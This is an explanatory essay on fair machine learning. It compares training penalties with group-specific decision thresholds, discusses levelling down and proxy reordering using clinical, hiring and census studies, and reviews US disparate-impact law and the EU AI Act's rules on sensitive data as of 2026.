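A gap can close because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse. The second case is called levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to it most strongly when the better-off group's loss helps nobody.

One example is a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can flag more Black patients about whom the model is unsure, which also produces more false alarms, until the number of false alarms becomes unacceptable. If a gap remains, the developer must reclassify some white patients from high risk to low risk to satisfy a rule that requires equality. Doctors would then miss more cancers among white patients without finding any more among Black patients.

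Ordinary model selection picks the most accurate model with a small gap between groups, which favors models that close the gap partly by lowering the better-off group's rate. Changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have them, so raising one group's rate while lowering the other's usually loses less accuracy than raising the worse-off group's rate to match.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two software toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, on census and credit data. In each case the worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost. They complain that researchers usually report only the gap between groups, which hides who lost and whether the loss was necessary. Google's ratios for Group 2 had this problem, since they improved while the group's own false positive rate did not.

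Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) provide the most direct evidence on training penalties in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They trained neural networks on three databases of hospital records, the largest with about 8 million patients, to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and group attribute, they tested an MMD penalty and a penalty on differences in average scores. They used each penalty to target demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalized odds separately, with ten penalty weights from 0.001 to 10.

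With few exceptions, larger weights on the penalties for equality of opportunity and equalized odds made predictions worse for every group. In the readmission model, the strongest penalty for equality of opportunity between age groups nearly eliminated the differences in scores but greatly reduced the AUC for every age group. Calibration within groups generally worsened too. In one test, the strongest penalty widened the gap between the sexes that it was meant to close, from 0.0056 to 0.0069 on the study's measure of distance between score distributions.

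The penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. Some hardly changed the predictions, and some improved them for a group. In the readmission model, the AUC for Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69 at a penalty weight of 3.6.

Some of the damage may come from the method rather than the criteria. Pfohl and colleagues tuned each network's settings without a penalty, then used the same settings at every penalty weight. They also suggest that adjustable constraints might achieve the same equality with less damage.

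Other studies disagree about how common levelling down is. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, Zietlow and colleagues found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. Error rates were not measured on held-out data for any of the methods they examined, so training may simply have produced worse models. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) describes a constraint that was meant to equalise the share of positive decisions that are wrong but raised that share in both groups on synthetic data.

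On tabular data, by contrast, *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that all eight methods it tested produced a zero-sum trade-off, in which one group gained and the other lost. The privileged group's positive decision rate fell sharply in 31% to 63% of tasks, depending on the method.

This kind of transfer is easier to defend than a loss that helps nobody. If a bank can make only 1,000 loans, giving more to one group means giving fewer to the other. The number of cancer warnings is limited only if there are too few scans. For loans or job interviews, the total number of positive decisions shows whether opportunities moved to the other group or disappeared.

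*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to reduce demographic differences in who sees ads for opportunities such as jobs and housing. The settlement's metrics improved, but the system made the ads more expensive for advertisers, so fewer people saw them. The system adjusts ad delivery rather than model training, but a training penalty on the gap between groups would also fail to account for a fall in total views. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found in simulations of an ad platform that holding the total number of ad views fixed ensures that a fairness constraint benefits at least one group.

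Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones, such as requiring a model to find at least 80% of cancers in every group. They show that such rules can help worse-off groups without harming groups already above the minimum. Accuracy falls, however, because the model must change decisions about which it is more confident. A training penalty could work similarly by measuring each group's shortfall below the minimum instead of the difference between groups.

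Philosophers have long debated whether levelling down can ever be right. A strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake, sees some good in abolishing public housing if that makes everyone equal. Most egalitarians also value welfare, and other philosophers care most about the worst off or about everyone having enough. Equality can also reduce stigma or conflict, and these benefits might outweigh a loss to the better-off group. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this in principle but argue that fairness researchers rarely collect the evidence needed to show it.

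### Reading a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots one model for each penalty weight λ, usually with accuracy on one axis and the decision gap between groups on the other. At a minimum of the penalised loss, reducing the penalty by a further small amount raises the main loss by about λ times that amount. At λ = 2, for example, cutting the penalty by another 0.01 raises the main loss by about 0.02. No such rule connects λ with accuracy or the decision gap, so the developer has to measure both.

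The curve also needs a baseline, which can be made by mixing the unpenalised model with one that gives everyone the same decision, choosing between them at random for each person. These mixtures lie on the straight line between the two models, so a penalty is worth using only where its curve runs above that line. In Prost and colleagues' experiment on Adult, the most heavily penalised correlation model was far below the line and MMD far above it.

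When a paper reports each method at only one gap, the choice of gap can reverse the ranking. Suppose penalty P is 84% accurate at a gap of 6 points and 78% at a gap of 2, while penalty Q is 83% accurate at a gap of 6 and 82% at a gap of 2. P is one point more accurate at the 6-point gap, but Q is four points more accurate at the 2-point gap. The useful comparison is at the gap the developer is willing to accept.

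Overall accuracy can also hide which groups get worse predictions, so each group needs its own curve. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) plots the groups' losses against each other. It compares the models produced by increasing a penalty's weight with the Pareto front, the set of models for which no group's loss can fall without another's rising. In tests with logistic regression on US employment data, it finds the penalty inefficient, meaning other models could lower some group's loss without raising another's. That penalty targeted individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar predictions, so the result may not hold for penalties on gaps between groups.

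The starting model also affects the curve. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) studies a base model that one company trains with a fairness penalty and another fine-tunes with its own penalty. A stronger first penalty gave the second company a worse trade-off, and the first penalty mattered more than the second company's choice of fairness criterion. Someone who plotted a curve for the second stage alone would attribute the worse trade-off to the second company's penalty, when the base model had caused it.

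*AI Supply Chains* plots every fine-tuned model and takes the outermost points as the frontier. Plotting every model shows how much the results vary, but when models differ partly by chance, the outermost points also reflect good luck. A developer who uses the frontier to choose λ should do so on validation data, then measure accuracy and the gap once on separate test data.

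## A training penalty or separate thresholds for each group

A developer can also narrow the gap without changing training. They train the most accurate model they can, then give each group its own decision threshold. Hardt and colleagues worked out this method, a form of post-processing, in the paper that defined equality of opportunity.

### How to choose the thresholds

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score above 0.5. Of the people who would repay, 80% get a loan in group A and 60% in group B. Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 might raise B's rate to 80%. Raising A's threshold to 0.6 might instead lower A's rate to 60%, and thresholds of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B might bring both rates to 70%. All three choices satisfy equality of opportunity, so the lender can pick the one with the lowest total cost from bad loans and missed good ones. Hardt and colleagues show that this cost is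 a convex function of the common rate, so a simple search finds the minimum.

Equalized odds is harder because both error rates must match, and one threshold per group may not be enough. Suppose the model finds 80% of true positives in group A with a false positive rate of 20%, but only 70% in group B at the same false positive rate. The system can match them by ignoring the scores of a random sixth of group A and accepting one in five of them at random. Group A's true positive rate is then 5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 20% = 70%, and its false positive rate is still 20%. Group B gains nothing from this, but Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in the incentive to predict better for group B, since the decision maker can recover the lost accuracy only that way.

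### Why thresholds are optimal when scores are accurate

If each score is the true probability of a positive label given everything known about the person, including their group, then any classifier that meets the fairness criterion can be replaced by a rule that uses only the score and the group and is just as accurate and fair. For example, suppose the classifier accepts 40% of the members of group A with a score of 0.7, perhaps choosing them by their other features. Accepting a random 40% of them instead leaves the expected numbers of correct and wrong decisions unchanged, because each has the same 70% chance of a positive label. Making the same change for every score and group produces the full rule.

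Real scores only approximate the ideal model's. Hardt and colleagues bound the loss this adds to fair decisions at 2√2 times the largest error in any group's true or false positive rate at any threshold, when a wrong decision has a loss of at most 1. If those rates are all within 0.01 of the ideal model's, fair decisions based on the scores have an average loss at most about 0.028 higher than the best possible fair decisions.

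Separate thresholds and fairness penalties both use only scores, labels and groups, whose joint distribution can be the same whether or not a score profiles people. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary worlds. In the first, the score combines relevant information, such as a driving record, with the group itself, so it profiles people. In the second, the score is a person's wealth, which determines whether they repay and happens to differ between groups. They choose the numbers so that the joint distribution is identical in both worlds, which means equalized odds requires the same correction in each. That correction removes the profiling in the first world, but in the second it treats equally wealthy people differently because of their group.

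### Proxies and reordering within a group

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examine methods that use the group attribute in training but not in the finished model. They call these methods disparate learning processes, a term that covers the covariance, correlation and MMD penalties as Zafar and colleagues and Google used them. A model trained this way can treat the groups differently only through other features related to group membership.

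If the other features reveal the group completely, a flexible enough model can reconstruct it and apply group thresholds in disguise. If they reveal it partly, the model has to guess, and it guesses wrong for people who resemble the other group. The formula that Song and colleagues derived for demographic parity shows the effect. The best decision without the group attribute is positive when:

r > 0.5 + λ × (q − p)

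Here r is the probability of a positive label, q is the probability that the person is a man, judging from the other features, and p is the share of men. Suppose p = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, and consider two women:

| | r | q | Threshold that applies to her | Decision without a penalty | Decision with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Accept | Reject |
| Second woman | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.35 | Reject | Accept |

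The penalty has put the less qualified woman ahead of the more qualified one because the first has features more common among men. If the system knew each person's sex, q would be 0 or 1, and the same formula would give a threshold of 0.25 for every woman and 0.75 for every man. The order within each sex would then follow r.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that separate thresholds are at least as accurate as any other method that accepts the same share of each group. For a given share, accuracy is highest when a rule accepts the members with the highest probabilities, which is what group thresholds do. The result holds even under the requirement that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a positive decision. Like Hardt and colleagues' argument, it assumes that the probabilities are accurate.

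Lipton and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simulated hiring dataset of 2,000 people. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, and men averaged 11 years of it and women 5. Women also had longer hair on average, which had played no part in hiring. (The paper's formulas give long hair and long experience to the same group, but its text and figure do not.) Lipton and colleagues trained a model with the covariance constraint, using Zafar and colleagues' own code. The model nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their places because their hair was short, although the simulated employers would have hired someone with 12 years about 99% of the time. Several men gained places because their hair was long.

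The second test used real applications from about 9,000 people to a computer science master's programme at a large US university. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The features predicted an applicant's sex only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, the covariance constraint turned 43 admissions into rejections in the half of the data used for testing, and five of the 43 were women whose other features were more typical of men.

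The constraint raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%. Separate thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and about 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. The advantage of separate thresholds at equal accuracy is therefore tiny, and so is the number of women harmed. The more important difference is that the constraint could not raise the ratio above 77.6%, because the features contained so little information about sex.

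Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The ratio in this table is the protected group's positive rate divided by the other group's, and the thresholds are set to match the constrained model's accuracy.

| Dataset | Protected group | No constraint: accuracy, ratio | Covariance constraint: accuracy, ratio | Separate thresholds: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | Women | 85%, 31% | 85%, 29% | 53% |
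| Marketing (Bank) | Married people | 89%, 82% | 89%, 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Women | 82%, 88% | 74%, 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | Married people | 87%, 65% | 86%, 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | Married people | 80%, 49% | 79%, 84% | 100% |

Thresholds did much better than the constraint on four of the five datasets. But the constraint's results look worse than they should. On Adult it did not narrow the gap at all, whereas Zafar and colleagues had narrowed it steadily on the same census data. On the credit data it lowered both accuracy and the ratio. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the approximate training method and stress that they did not set out to beat one particular constraint. Their theorem applies to every method that hides the group attribute.

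They add two practical objections. Developers who rely on proxies have a reason to collect more of them, even features that are useless for predicting the outcome. A penalty also changes the scores themselves, so it is no longer clear what a score of 0.7 means, while separate thresholds leave the scores unchanged and make the policy choice visible to officials. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that, in admissions, such a method would favour applicants in sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. This would disadvantage women who entered the male-dominated field, and the incentive could reinforce the original pattern.

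The same problem can arise with an MMD penalty. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, study models that predict a number, such as a wage, and must give both groups the same distribution of predictions without using the group. Suppose the features follow a normal distribution in each group, with different averages and twice the variance in group 2. Any linear prediction then also has twice the variance in group 2, so a linear model can give both groups the same distribution only by making the same prediction for everyone. A covariance constraint would not restrict the difference in spread, but an MMD penalty would, and a strong one would push a linear model towards that useless constant. If the model knows the group, it can divide group 2's predictions by √2 and shift them. Chzhen and Schreuder construct a more complex rule that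 works without the group, but they advise against using it because it has to infer people's groups and misclassifies those who resemble the other one.

### A comparison of 11,000 models

Researchers have published hundreds of methods that they say improve on group thresholds. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two mistakes made many of the claimed improvements look larger than they were. Researchers often compared methods built on different underlying models, so a new method could win because its model produced better scores. They also usually required thresholds to equalise error rates exactly, but allowed the new method to leave a gap between groups.

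To fix the second mistake, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. Allowing a gap also reduces the need for random decisions. In one of their examples, a gap of 5 points removed the need entirely.

Their remedy for the first mistake is to reverse the correction, which they call unprocessing. They take a model trained for fairness, keep its scores, and choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy with no fairness requirement. This shows how good the underlying scores are, and lets them compare fair and ordinary models on equal terms. For each dataset they then did the following:

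1. They trained 50 versions, with randomly chosen settings, of each of 20 methods. Four were ordinary models, and the other 16 combined such models with five fairness methods that change the data or the training.
2. They unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, ignoring fairness.
3. They set thresholds on that single model for every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point.
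4. They compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

The main experiments used five tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, such as predicting income or health insurance coverage, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each and four racial groups. The experiments covered about 11,000 trained models in total, including those for a medical survey and for versions of the tasks with two groups. Unfairness was measured as the larger of two gaps between groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates.

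With separate thresholds for each group, the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Setting thresholds also takes little computation, whereas exponentiated gradient, one of the better training methods, took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was based on.

In three of the five survey tasks, a fairness method used in training produced the model with the best scores, so the experiments did not show that such methods are useless. Cruz and Hardt interpret this as a gain in accuracy, which thresholds can then turn into fairness. They acknowledge known counterexamples in which post-processing is not optimal, but none arose in their data.

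Cruz and Hardt's results are limited here because they did not test the covariance, correlation or MMD penalties and used only tabular data, where ordinary models can come close to the best possible scores. Image models trained on few examples from a rare group may not. On COMPAS, by contrast, Zafar and colleagues' corrected constraint was about 2 points more accurate than separate thresholds at similar gaps, though each test set had fewer than 1,600 people. Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out because of problems in how its data was gathered.

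The larger limit of the comparison is that group thresholds require knowing each person's group for every decision, so it applies only when a developer has that information and can lawfully use it.

### When the system does not know the group

Many services can't meet that condition because, like Google with its policy classifier, they know the group of only a few users. That is enough to train with a penalty but not to apply separate thresholds to everyone.

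This also weakens Lipton and colleagues' objection. If the group is unknown, the developer cannot set a threshold for each group, so the fair comparison is with other methods that don't use the group. A service could estimate each person's group from other data and adjust the threshold to match, but it would then be using q explicitly in the formula above and would reorder people within groups in the same way. Song and colleagues' result implies that even the best rule without the group attribute reorders people within groups. Hiding the group therefore causes reordering, whatever the training method. The developer can avoid it only by learning people's groups, accepting a larger gap, or finding features that predict the outcome better.

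How much harm the reordering does depends on the task. In Lipton and colleagues' examples, people compete for scarce places, and a woman with 12 years' experience has a strong complaint if she loses to someone less qualified. In a content filter, a penalty on true negatives changes which acceptable posts the filter wrongly removes. This could still be unfair to individual users, and the developer can check by counting how many members of the disadvantaged group lost a correct decision.

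Developers can also use both methods together when they know the group for some decisions. Veldanda and colleagues, for instance, trained with MinDiff and then set separate thresholds for men and women.

### US law in late 2026

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another without adequate justification. Setting a separate threshold for each group is clearly disparate treatment. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, has prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is less clear whether a training penalty counts as an adjustment, because the resulting model scores everyone in the same way.

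Penalties therefore seemed able to reduce disparate impact without disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues doubted this in 2017, because disparate treatment legally includes intentional discrimination through proxies, such as the literacy tests once used to keep people from voting. Since then, the federal government has turned against disparate impact liability.

The change began with Executive Order 14281 in 2025. That December, the Justice Department's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Transportation Department did the same in 2026. So did the Education Department, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the health department, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to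 Determine Discrimination* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The most important step for hiring models came on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's legal advisers issued an opinion for the EEOC, the agency that enforces Title VII. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), they conclude that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they can make an employer liable for unequal results alone. On their reading, unequal results matter only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. A lawsuit then has three steps:

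1. The person who sues must show that a specific practice caused the difference.
2. The employer must show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. This is easy to meet, because the opinion presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related.
3. The person who sues must then show that an available alternative would serve the employer equally well with less disparity.

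Trade-off curves have a legal use in the last step. A penalised model that matches the employer's in accuracy and cost but has a smaller gap could be evidence of such an alternative. A model that is a point less accurate probably could not, since under the opinion the employer would win wherever effectiveness or cost is reasonably debatable.

The Office of Legal Counsel opinion also treats even a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, because the measure disadvantages the group whose share falls. The opinion does not discuss machine learning, but a developer who adds a racial fairness penalty to a hiring model does so to change the balance of outcomes, and the penalty weight shows how strongly the developer pursued that goal. Under the opinion's reasoning, hiding race from the finished model would not protect the employer, and the legal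 difference between a penalty and separate thresholds would be small.

The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It also leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An employer could therefore face claims both for leaving a gap between groups and for how it closed the gap. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty over whether employers should keep testing their hiring tools for unequal results.

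The EEOC rescinded its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action with a rule published on 6 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026). In October the White House was reviewing the EEOC's plan to also withdraw the 1978 guidelines that contain the 80% rule, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

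### The EU AI Act and sensitive data

Under European law, a developer may not be allowed to hold the group labels in the first place. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of sensitive data, including race, ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age don't count as sensitive, so a developer can collect them under the ordinary rules.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Their providers may process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period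 ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems, and to organisations that use AI systems as well as providers.

These conditions suit a training penalty better than separate thresholds. With a penalty, the developer needs the labels only to train and test the model, and can then delete them. Separate thresholds would require the ethnic origin of every new applicant for as long as the system runs, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data once the bias is corrected.
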